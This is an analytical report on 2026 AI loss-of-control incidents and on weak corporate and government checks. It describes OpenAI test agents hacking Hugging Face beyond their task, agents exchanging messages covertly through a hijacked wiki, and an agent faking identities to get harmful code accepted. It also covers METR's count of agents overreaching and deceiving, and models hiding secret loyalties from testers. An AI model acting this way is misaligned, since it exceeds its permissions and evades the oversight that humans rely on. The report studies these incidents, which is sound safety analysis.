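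The investigators could say very little about how OpenAI had handled the warnings. The company limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the May sighting. Nearly all the records they read dated from 7 July or later, so they learned little about the alarm of 27 June either. They and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, all about the models and the test. The investigators weren't asked to assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned repairs, or how the behaviour had arisen in training. The history of missed warnings therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI's own account.

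The investigators also couldn't run the main model themselves or search OpenAI's systems directly, and could only ask for data. They had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them far too long to read, so they gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. They found no case of it lying to them, but couldn't rule out that it had.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published text. METR says that, apart from the gaps it points out, OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It also admits that the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of its drafting and editing.

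Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, call the limits of the investigation "terrifying". That seems harsh on OpenAI, which had planned a two-day visit, invited the investigators back twice to fill gaps in their data and let them question nine of its researchers. Still, OpenAI decided what they could examine. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams, who want a federal body to investigate such incidents, say that as far as they know, everyone who had examined this one did so with the company's consent.

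### Other incidents and late disclosures

Anthropic's models broke into three organisations during tests of their hacking ability. They had internet access because Irregular, a contractor running the tests, had given it to them by mistake, not because they had escaped. An OpenAI model got into a real website in a similar case involving the same contractor, according to Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us*. Two rival developers were exposed to one contractor's error, which a company that checked only its own procedures could have missed. Meta later reported that its models had hacked real systems during pre-release tests, and Google disclosed similar incidents.

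Commercial pressure can't explain all of these failures. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body with no product to launch, deliberately gave models from Anthropic and OpenAI internet access for a test. One agent invented several identities to persuade a volunteer to accept harmful code into a public software project. In every case that Transformer reviewed, including this one, the people responsible took at least several days, and sometimes weeks or months, to notice the behaviour. Testers seem to have been unprepared for agents that act over long periods.

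The public often learned of incidents even later. OpenAI's agents had also taken over an old German-language wiki to exchange messages, and Moody (2026) writes in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* that the company apparently knew many months before the public did. In September there were reports that AI agents had broken into an Australian government website and targeted the sites of three US federal agencies. According to Digital Trends' *AI giants are probing 'tens of thousands' of security incidents*, companies announced most of the known incidents weeks or months after the behaviour was discovered. A delay of a few weeks may be justified while engineers fix a weakness that others could exploit, but a longer one leaves other developers running the same kind of test without the warning, much as the crew of the *Deepwater Horizon* never received the lessons from the North Sea.

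California's lawsuit contains the most serious claim about disclosure. SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, relaying an NBC News report, describes an allegation that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in testing more than 80 times, but had disclosed only 27 of these cases. If so, the public knew of at most a third of them. The undisclosed cases could be trivial, but outsiders can't judge that until someone publishes them.

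### How many incidents have there been?

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, the most careful public count, lists 44 cases of an agent taking steps clearly against its user's intention. METR began collecting them for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a study of the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. Of the 44 cases, METR found 18 in its own tests and 24 in public documents, and companies shared the other two anonymously. The count excludes tests designed to provoke bad behaviour.

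METR rated each case on how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task and on how much it deceived people. The ratings have four levels, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. Claude Opus 4.7 then scored each case within its level, although seven of the cases come from Anthropic's report on that model. In 25 cases the agent both overreached and deceived, and in five it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer inspection. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs. METR concludes that routine monitoring, if applied, could have caught all 44 cases.

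The number of cases doesn't measure how common such behaviour is. METR chose the most interesting cases from its own tests, where it had found more than 100 instances of successful cheating. Of the 24 public cases, 21 come from Anthropic's reports on its models, most likely because Anthropic publishes more of them, and a company that hid everything would have no public cases on the list.

Other methods give very different totals. The Loss of Control Observatory, a project with UK government backing, has recorded more than 1,600 incidents in 2026, according to Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026). It collects them from posts on the social network X and uses the term "loss of control" much more loosely than this report. In one case, an agent took someone else off the waiting list for a gym class so that its user could have the place. Reports nearly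 doubled in July, but OpenAI disclosed the break-in that month, so the rise may only reflect more people looking for such behaviour and posting about it. Digital Trends cites unnamed sources who say that developers and researchers are reviewing tens of thousands of episodes, some of which were ordinary security exercises.

### How good is the companies' defence?

None of these incidents caused a catastrophe. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data or products, and Hugging Face found that the intruders had accessed five customer datasets. The companies also voluntarily published a good deal of information. Without OpenAI's report, critics would not know about the decision of 27 June. In September, OpenAI disclosed six more cases and announced a regular system for reporting such cases, according to The Indian Express' *How 'rogue' AI agents became a 'warning shot' about humans losing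 control*. OpenAI also paused some of its work.

OpenAI argues that the safeguards in its products would have flagged the behaviour. In experiments after the incident, agents running with its products' instructions and software were less than one hundredth as likely to attack systems outside their task. A second model that reviews risky actions would have caught most of the dangerous ones in the transcripts OpenAI tried it on. These results are preliminary, and OpenAI produced them itself after it knew what to look for. Even if they are confirmed, they are reassuring mainly about customers' use of the products. The main model in the incident was never meant for release, and OpenAI had deliberately switched safeguards off. Developers will have to keep running tests with safeguards off to find out what their models can do, so the safety of those tests depends on other protections.

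OpenAI also describes the incident as an outlier, caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages between agents. Each part was foreseeable, even if the combination was rare. ExploitGym's creators had warned that some tasks might be impossible, and no model had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks. OpenAI had trained the model to be persistent, and staff had seen the message board in May. The combination resembles one of Perrow's normal accidents, except that the tests weren't tightly coupled when the first warnings came, so OpenAI could have stopped ExploitGym for a week on 27 June.

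The new rules address that decision more directly than the product safeguards do. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. If staff can't conclusively show within another 30 minutes that a severe alarm is false, they are expected to pause the work. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. On 27 June, by contrast, the test continued because nobody saw a need to stop it, and on the night before *Challenger*'s launch, Thiokol's engineers had to prove that the flight was unsafe.

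OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. But an alarm had already reached its staff two weeks before it, so earlier alarms would probably help less than the duty to pause. That duty will be hardest to keep when many alarms turn out to be false and every pause delays a launch. NASA also had a formal constraint on launches but repeatedly waived it.

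## Who inside a company could stop a dangerous project?

OpenAI's new duty to pause lets staff interrupt work temporarily, but more senior people decide whether it stays stopped. They do sometimes stop work. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) reports that OpenAI held back a new model in September 2026 after it did badly in safety evaluations. It's much less clear who could stop a project that the chief executive wanted to continue.

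### Safety teams

A safety team can usually only advise. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a staff committee called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and the company's leaders make the final decision. The same leaders set the safety teams' budgets and appoint their managers.

In July 2023, OpenAI created a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI much smarter than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024. OpenAI disbanded the team and said it would spread the work across its other research groups. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. *Fortune* then reported that the team had never received the promised share.

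OpenAI's Preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause a catastrophe, also changed leaders often. The company moved the team's first head, Aleksander Madry, to research on AI reasoning in July 2024, according to NBC Los Angeles' *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry*. His successor stepped down in 2025 to become an intern on a healthcare team. A company spokesperson quoted in Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* said several teams now shared the preparedness work.

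In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, shortly after the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI reportedly described the change as "streamlining" (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*). The company then denied disbanding the team and said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the newspaper hasn't withdrawn its report, and nobody disputes that senior staff in existing teams now handle the separate risks.

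The dispute is therefore partly about a name. Specialists may do better work when they sit close to the people building the models. But the July incident involved hacking, impossible tasks and agents that organised themselves, so no single specialism covered it. Under the new arrangement, Jain has to connect problems like these across specialisms, and Turner's accident reports suggest that organisations often fail to do this.

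### Boards

Unlike a safety team, a board of directors can dismiss the chief executive. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. A non-profit controlled OpenAI at the time, and its directors owed their duty to its mission rather than to investors, which made the board a strong check on paper.

The dismissal lasted five days. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and to any staff who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Many of them had been about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at around $86 billion. Had they left, the directors would have controlled a company with almost no staff. Altman returned, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. The board had given a clear instruction but had too little power to enforce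 it, like the heater too small for the weather in Chin and colleagues' account of control.

The OpenAI board's dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023 is a poor test of how a board would handle a dangerous project. A law firm that reviewed the dismissal for the new board found that it was caused by a breakdown of trust, not by worries about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said later that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about safety processes. The directors also told staff almost nothing at the time. A board that could show employees evidence of a specific danger might keep more of their support.

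When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26% of the business and the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. Under terms agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, directors must consider only the mission when deciding safety questions, and the foundation's safety committee can halt the release of a model. That is a more specific power than the old board had. However, nearly the same people sat on both boards at first, so the foundation was largely overseeing itself. The power to halt releases also might not have helped in the July incident, because the main model involved was never meant for release.

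Anthropic gave some of this power to outsiders. The five trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company and elect four of its seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). They could therefore elect a board majority willing to stop a project. In 2024 Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks the safety practices of AI companies, argued that the trust might be powerless because a large enough majority of stockholders could change its rules without the trustees' consent, and Anthropic hadn't published how large that majority had to be.

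The documents for Anthropic's 2026 stock-market listing show that its seven co-founders jointly hold one share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which he thinks looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, the founders' share disappears only after their joint company has had fewer than three of them for 90 days and another 450 days have passed. Until then, the trust is unlikely to stop something that the founders and most of the staff want to do.

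### What a stock-market listing changes

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, after an offering that raised $81.3 billion, the largest on record. Owners of a listed company can normally replace its directors, but The Tech Portal notes that Anthropic's public shareholders can't outvote the founders or the trust. They therefore can't force the company to pause a project or to resume one it has paused.

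Investors without votes can still influence a company. Employees can now see the value of their shares change daily, and most could sell up to a tenth of their holdings from the first day of trading. By the end of September, Anthropic had committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within a year. At the third quarter's pace, its revenue would be about $68 billion a year. More than 80% of the latest quarter's revenue came from models less than six months old, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. A pause wouldn't end that income at once, because customers could keep using the existing models, but some would probably move to a rival's newer ones.

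In the short run, the listing makes it easier for Anthropic to afford a pause. Even before the listing, the company had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments, nearly twice what it owed under those commitments over the next year. The financial pressure will grow later, when Anthropic has to earn enough to pay for the rest of the commitments.

Anthropic's prospectus warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*). It also warns that safety measures could slow the company relative to competitors. Companies list every risk they can think of so that investors can't later claim nobody told them, so such warnings are weak evidence of what managers believe. The warning about safety measures may still be useful, because shareholders who had read it would find it harder to sue over a pause. But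 the prospectus also presents Claude's help in building its own successors as a competitive advantage, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*. A cautious company might one day have to stop that kind of work.

Critics emphasised this contradiction. The day before trading began, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI that, by the company's own account, could escape human control. It also says that Anthropic has "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and lobbied for self-serving regulation. *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (The National, 2026) reports that at least 80 people had signed at the launch and that Anthropic did not immediately respond. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the signatories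 include both campaigners for a pause and people who want AI built as fast as possible.

A shared ideology can't explain such a broad alliance, though some signatories run AI companies. The charge about pledges is right in substance, but "quietly" is wrong for the promise to pause, because Anthropic publicly explained dropping it.

Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that, on the day of the listing, Dario Amodei promised Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident its systems were safe and would not bend to business pressure. This goes further than the company's written policy, under which it would delay only if it had a lead. thezvi likewise reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic won't slow down alone. The policy and prospectus are a better guide to what the company would do, because it wrote them for people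 who might hold it to its commitments.

OpenAI filed confidentially for its own listing in June 2026. By August a listing in 2027 seemed more likely, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026). At the end of September, the Los Angeles Times reported that Altman had signalled the company wouldn't go ahead amid mounting safety risks.

### Employees

Employees have no formal power to stop a project, but they can threaten to leave. In 2023, OpenAI's staff used that threat to make the board bring back the chief executive it had fired, and many of them had a financial interest in his return. Employees could use the same threat against a dangerous project if enough of them knew about it and agreed that it was dangerous.

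For years, OpenAI made it costly for former employees to criticise the company. In May 2024, *Vox* reported that departing staff had to sign a lifelong promise not to do so, or risk losing shares they had already earned. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he was embarrassed, hadn't known about the provision, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares. *Vox* then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI the power to take them back. OpenAI released former staff from the promise. The next month, a group of current and former employees wrote in an open letter that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" were not enough to overcome AI companies' financial incentives to avoid oversight.

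The law now gives some protection to employees who report dangers. Since January 2026, California's Senate Bill 53 has barred frontier developers from punishing certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the bill's own rules. It covers staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and they can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company has to prove that it would have dismissed the person anyway. In the European Union, whistleblower protection has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

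The California law doesn't list journalists or independent evaluators among the people staff may report to, which may matter in the most prominent dispute so far. On 1 October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, for mishandling sensitive information, according to Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026). Korbak was the main technical contact for METR and Redwood Research during their investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Balesni also worked on the incident.

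KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports the reasons OpenAI gave for firing three employees and how they responded. Korbak says OpenAI told him it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. Balesni says OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denies sharing company secrets. Wang says OpenAI cited her access to an executive's email, which she says she had once needed for work and couldn't get the IT department to remove. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak attributes his firing to his months of warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

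OpenAI says that the three safety researchers it fired broke its policies more than once, that the violations went beyond work with an outside evaluator, and that it doesn't dismiss people for raising concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* prints the company's statement, which refers to a breach that the researchers' letter did not describe. The company gave no details and said that it generally keeps employment matters private.

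Outsiders can't tell whether the dismissals were retaliation. Suspicion is reasonable, because the three people had helped outsiders examine the company's worst incident. But people in such jobs also handle more sensitive material and have more chances to break the rules about it. Either way, staff who don't know why OpenAI dismissed them may decide it's safer not to talk to outside evaluators at all, just as the company prepares to give such evaluators permanent access.

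### What people who leave can tell us

Several people resigned over safety in 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, accused the two companies in September of putting the race for more powerful models ahead of safety, according to ABC Color's *Científicos y juristas advierten que Anthropic no es segura* (2026). David Robinson left OpenAI's safety staff that month and criticised its practices in *The Atlantic*. OpenAI's ethics chief, chief futurist and a safety leader had also left by August, though their departures alone don't show that they objected to the company's practices.

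Former employees are the best public source on some matters, because they know what they asked for, who refused it and what reasons they were given. Leike's complaint about computing power, for instance, concerned events he had witnessed, and OpenAI could have published figures to refute it. People who give up money to speak are also more credible, because they have less to gain from exaggerating.

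Testimony from former employees can't show how common the problems they describe are. The most worried people are the most likely to resign, while satisfied colleagues have little reason to write about their work. Anger may also bias the accounts of people who were dismissed. But silence is weak evidence that staff were content, since former OpenAI employees risked losing their shares if they spoke out. A researcher who saw managers ignore a warning has good evidence about those managers, but no special knowledge of how likely AI is to cause human extinction.

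### When a leader no longer needs the staff

All these checks depend on the company needing people who can refuse. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove that need. Anyone trying to seize power today needs soldiers, officials or engineers to cooperate, and any of them can refuse or warn others. If AI systems did the same work, a few people, or even one, could seize power without that cooperation.

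A leader might openly have AI systems trained to obey him or her. Someone with access to the training might secretly build in a loyalty, which later models could inherit if the current ones helped to build them. A small group could also keep the most capable models for itself and use them to plan, persuade or hack. Davidson and colleagues worry mainly about someone seizing a state, but their argument applies to a company too. OpenAI's staff were able to bring Altman back because the company couldn't run without them. A chief executive with enough AI workers could ignore a threat to quit, replace a reluctant safety team, and have AI systems write the reports the board relies on.

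Suppose that a dangerous order needs ten people to carry it out, and each would independently refuse with a probability of 10%. The chance that at least one refuses is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65,

or about 65%. If ten copies of one AI model do the work instead, and the model has the same 10% chance of refusing, the copies will probably all refuse or all obey. The chance of a refusal is then only about 10%.

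Companies still need their staff. Claude reportedly accounted for more than 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, but the company had about 5,300 employees, and writing code is only part of their work.

### From control by a few to control by no one

If a chief executive used obedient AI to take over a company or a country, that would not be loss of control in the sense used here, because someone would still control the AI. The harm could be enormous, but it would call for different remedies. Making AI more obedient reduces the danger that nobody controls it, but can help a small group abuse it.

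A leader who used AI to rule without other people's consent could still lose control of the AI. Such a leader would have to remove the staff who might object, and they are often the ones who would notice a fault. If copies of one model then did the work and checked it, a single flaw could disable every safeguard, which is a common-cause failure. Secret loyalties add a further danger, because installing one means teaching a model to hide its aims from its testers. If the model learned slightly the wrong aim, as the coin-collecting agent did, their tests would be less likely to reveal it. Even without such a fault, a leader who got all their information through AI systems might keep giving orders long after losing the ability to tell whether the systems were following them.

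One objection is that a company depends on outsiders. Anthropic, for example, has agreed to buy $111 billion of computing from Google and $110 billion from Amazon, and either could refuse service to a leader who had plainly gone rogue. But they would have to notice in time, and both own large stakes in Anthropic, which might make them reluctant to act. Competitors may also limit what one leader could do. Models that anyone can download trail closed ones by about four months on average, according to Epoch AI research cited by Hürriyet Daily News. That comparison leaves out models that companies keep to themselves, and four months could be a long lead if AI were speeding up its own development.

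AI workers could also strengthen the checks. Developers could train models to refuse illegal orders and report them. Every copy would then refuse, whereas human staff might give in to pressure. Davidson and colleagues recommend something similar. This approach would work only if no single person could retrain the models, so the company would still need people who could block changes to training. Developers would also need to be confident that the models would refuse only when they should, because a model that wrongly resisted its operators would itself be a step towards loss of control.

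Concentrated power can sometimes make a project easier to stop. Anthropic's founders could order a halt tomorrow and no investor could outvote them, whereas if power were split among many owners, they might argue for weeks. But the founders would have to hear about the danger and believe it, which is less likely if the people who might have told them have left.

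## Why might governments fail to act in time?

If nobody inside a company stops a dangerous project, a government still could by banning the product, sending inspectors or imposing fines. But political economists have long argued that governments tend to act late or weakly against this kind of danger.

### Why rules tend to come late

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake. Suppose a safety rule would cost five AI developers $200 million a year each and be worth $10 a year to each of 300 million people. The rule would be worth having, because the public would gain $3 billion and the companies would lose $1 billion. But each company would be willing to spend millions to stop it, while hardly anyone would campaign for weeks to gain $10,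 especially if they would get the $10 anyway when others campaigned.

A law may still pass after a shock, but the companies then have a lasting reason to influence the agency that enforces it, while the public soon loses interest. The agency may come to serve the industry instead of the public, which is called regulatory capture. This can happen without bribes, because officials may hope for jobs in the industry or talk to its engineers so often that they start to see problems as the engineers do.

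Even an independent regulator may depend on the expertise of the AI companies it oversees. If its officials can't match a company's engineers, they have to trust the company's own tests and explanations. Elections also delay action, because voters notice the immediate burdens of a rule but don't see the disaster it prevented.

Even an honest and competent government would face a further difficulty, which the British scholar David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, a government could easily change how it develops but doesn't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, businesses and jobs depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

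### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is one of the most experienced safety regulators in the world, yet it approved an aircraft model that crashed twice within five months.

Boeing developed the 737 MAX under pressure to compete with the Airbus A320neo, according to the House Transportation Committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020). The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which made it less stable in some situations. Boeing therefore added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on only one of the two sensors that measured the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air.

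The FAA had to certify the design, but Congress had required it to delegate some of that work to manufacturers, as Good Morning America reported. Boeing employees checked Boeing's aircraft on the FAA's behalf. Some of them didn't pass on safety concerns about MCAS, according to Business Jet Traveler. Another agreed to let Boeing delay repairing an alert that warned pilots when the two sensors disagreed. The FAA later said that safety rules hadn't required the alert, but that it had to work because it was part of the approved design, according to a letter from House Transportation Committee Democrats. The same conflict of interest existed outside Boeing. An engineer told the Senate Commerce Committee that he had to test General Electric's engines for the FAA while also preparing them to pass.

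The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes two flights of the same Lion Air aircraft in Indonesia. On 28 October 2018, a faulty sensor made the flight-control software, MCAS, push the aircraft's nose down. An extra pilot in the cockpit realised what to do, and the crew cut the power to the part that MCAS was moving. The captain reported the warnings he had seen but not how the crew had saved the aircraft. The next day, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while a new crew tried to raise it, and the aircraft crashed into the sea with 189 people on board.

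After the first crash of a Boeing 737 MAX, the FAA analysed the risk and found that, without a fix, the aircraft could have more than 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, as Good Morning America reported. The FAA let it keep flying. On 10 March 2019, the same kind of failure brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight and killed 157 people, bringing the death toll from the two crashes to 346.

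The committee's Democratic staff blamed faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness by its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA", which they attributed to regulatory capture. They also found that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing", according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020). Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations, and the staff concluded that the regulations themselves must be flawed.

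Capture explains only part of this. Where Boeing withheld information, an independent regulator with too few engineers could have made the same mistake. Capture better explains why experts were overruled, because in those cases the FAA had the knowledge and didn't use it. The FAA replied that its certification processes "have consistently produced safe aircraft designs", according to AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters*. Flying had become much safer over the previous two decades, which probably made it easier to trust manufacturers with more of the checks.

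The FAA at least had the power to refuse to certify an aircraft. In the US, a company can use or sell a frontier AI model without any agency's approval, so the American dispute over AI is still mostly about whether to have a regulator at all.

### Who paid to influence the 2026 elections?

Two networks of political groups spent heavily in the US midterm elections to influence AI policy. Leading the Future, funded by OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and technology investors, wants light federal rules. Public First, whose donors include Anthropic's Dario Amodei, wants stricter ones.

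*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) used election filings to find that the networks spent $50.7 million on primaries. They spent $21.3 million of that supporting or opposing one candidate, Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI law and lost his race for Congress. Public First says it spent more than $63 million over the whole campaign, while Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

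Olson's argument implies that opponents of regulation would spend far more than its supporters, but they didn't. Technology money largely paid for both sides, though, so the public hadn't organised itself. A developer that already takes expensive precautions may also gain if the law imposes them on its rivals. The spending looks more like a dispute between a few interested parties than a contest between industry and the public.

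It's hard to tell what the money achieved. Leading the Future backed 48 candidates, of whom 41 won, compared with 10 of Public First's 17, but many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats. It also spent over $2 million on advertisements supporting Byron Donalds, the next governor of Florida, who then supported state AI rules that the group's funders opposed. After Bores's defeat, OpenAI's employees objected so strongly that Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million. By late October, only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. Observers told Sledge that the groups had noticed how unpopular AI had become.

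In an exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. This weakens the argument that short electoral horizons discourage politicians from acting, because they can now win votes at the next election by promising AI rules. But much of the anger was about jobs and data centres, and 43 cities voted to restrict data centres. Politicians can satisfy voters with these concerns without doing anything about loss of control.

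Blocking a law is also easier than passing one. From January 2027, Democrats will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats, but most bills need 60 votes, and President Trump could veto any that pass. He called the alarm about AI a "hoax" in September, according to NDTV. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special House panel on AI because it would reduce their authority. Meanwhile, more than two dozen House members from both parties have formed a caucus on AI safety.

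Companies can also lobby officials directly. In December 2025, the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 AI chips to approved Chinese customers, after months of lobbying by its chief executive, Jensen Huang. The lobbying may not have caused the decision, but few members of the public could have spent months lobbying the president against the sales.

### Attempts to override state laws

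The states have passed most American AI laws. Opponents of these laws want Congress to override them, which lawyers call preemption.

In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a larger bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and cut off some federal broadband money to states whose AI laws his administration considered "onerous". A draft House bill then proposed overriding state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy under which federal rules would override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's.

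Congress had passed none of these overrides by the end of November 2026. The latest bill, the FRONTIER Act, would as introduced have stopped states from imposing new requirements on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). These requirements are the most likely to reveal early signs of loss of control. Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two authors, has since proposed letting stricter state laws stand, but the other hasn't agreed.

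Federal pressure may have weakened or blocked state AI legislation even without a new federal law. Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one while the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI were suing over the original. In Utah, a bill requiring developers to publish safety plans and report incidents passed a House committee without opposition. The White House then told the state Senate's majority leader that the bill was "unfixable", and it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill's author, Republican Doug Fiefia, later beat a sitting state senator by more than two to one and plans to reintroduce it.

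### What existing rules can reach

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier developers, although New York's takes effect only in January 2027. California's Senate Bill 53 also covers some internal deployment, because large developers must regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. But the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is less than eight minutes of revenue for Anthropic at its recent pace of about $68 billion a year.

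The European Union can punish companies much more severely. Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to demand information from developers of general-purpose models and fine them up to 3% of their worldwide turnover, which would be about $2 billion at the same pace. The EU also postponed its rules for "high-risk" uses of AI until December 2027 and August 2028. This is a clear case of rules arriving late, but the rules mostly concern uses such as hiring and lending, so the delay has little effect on the risk of losing control of a frontier model.

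EU rules might not require a developer to tell the EU's AI Office if it lost control of a purely internal model. Developers of the most capable models must report serious incidents to the office, but that duty begins only when they place a model on the market, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. The main model in the Hugging Face break-in was for internal research and never reached the market. The duty might still apply through other models that took part, if OpenAI had already released them. This gap matters because internal tests often involve the newest models and the fewest safeguards.

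The US government's main response to the summer's incidents was a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026. No court can enforce it. If the companies choose and pay their auditors, those auditors could face the same conflict of interest as the Boeing employees who worked for the FAA. The day after the signing, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. An investigation can force companies to hand over documents, but it can't replace rules on what they must do before an accident.

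### The order that took two models offline

In June 2026, the US government showed that it can act very quickly. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the step unprecedented. Anthropic couldn't reliably separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for every customer.

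The US government believed that someone had found a way around the safeguards that stopped Fable from helping with hacking. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) replied that the method revealed only minor, known flaws, which other companies' models could also find. It said that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases. Anthropic also said it supported giving the government power to block unsafe models, as long as the process was transparent and set out in law.

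*White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that the warning came from Amazon, which has invested billions in Anthropic but also sells competing models. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own assessment of the risk. He also said there had been no review across government departments, because the law didn't require one. Without seeing the assessment, outsiders can't tell how much the government relied on a company with mixed interests.

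The letter's legal basis was also doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter cited a rule on military intelligence in particular countries but applied to foreigners from every country. Export rules also normally cover handing over a technology, whereas someone who types a question into Fable never receives the model. A lawsuit challenged the order within two weeks. If a court rejected the government's reading of the rules, officials might lack this power when they needed it.

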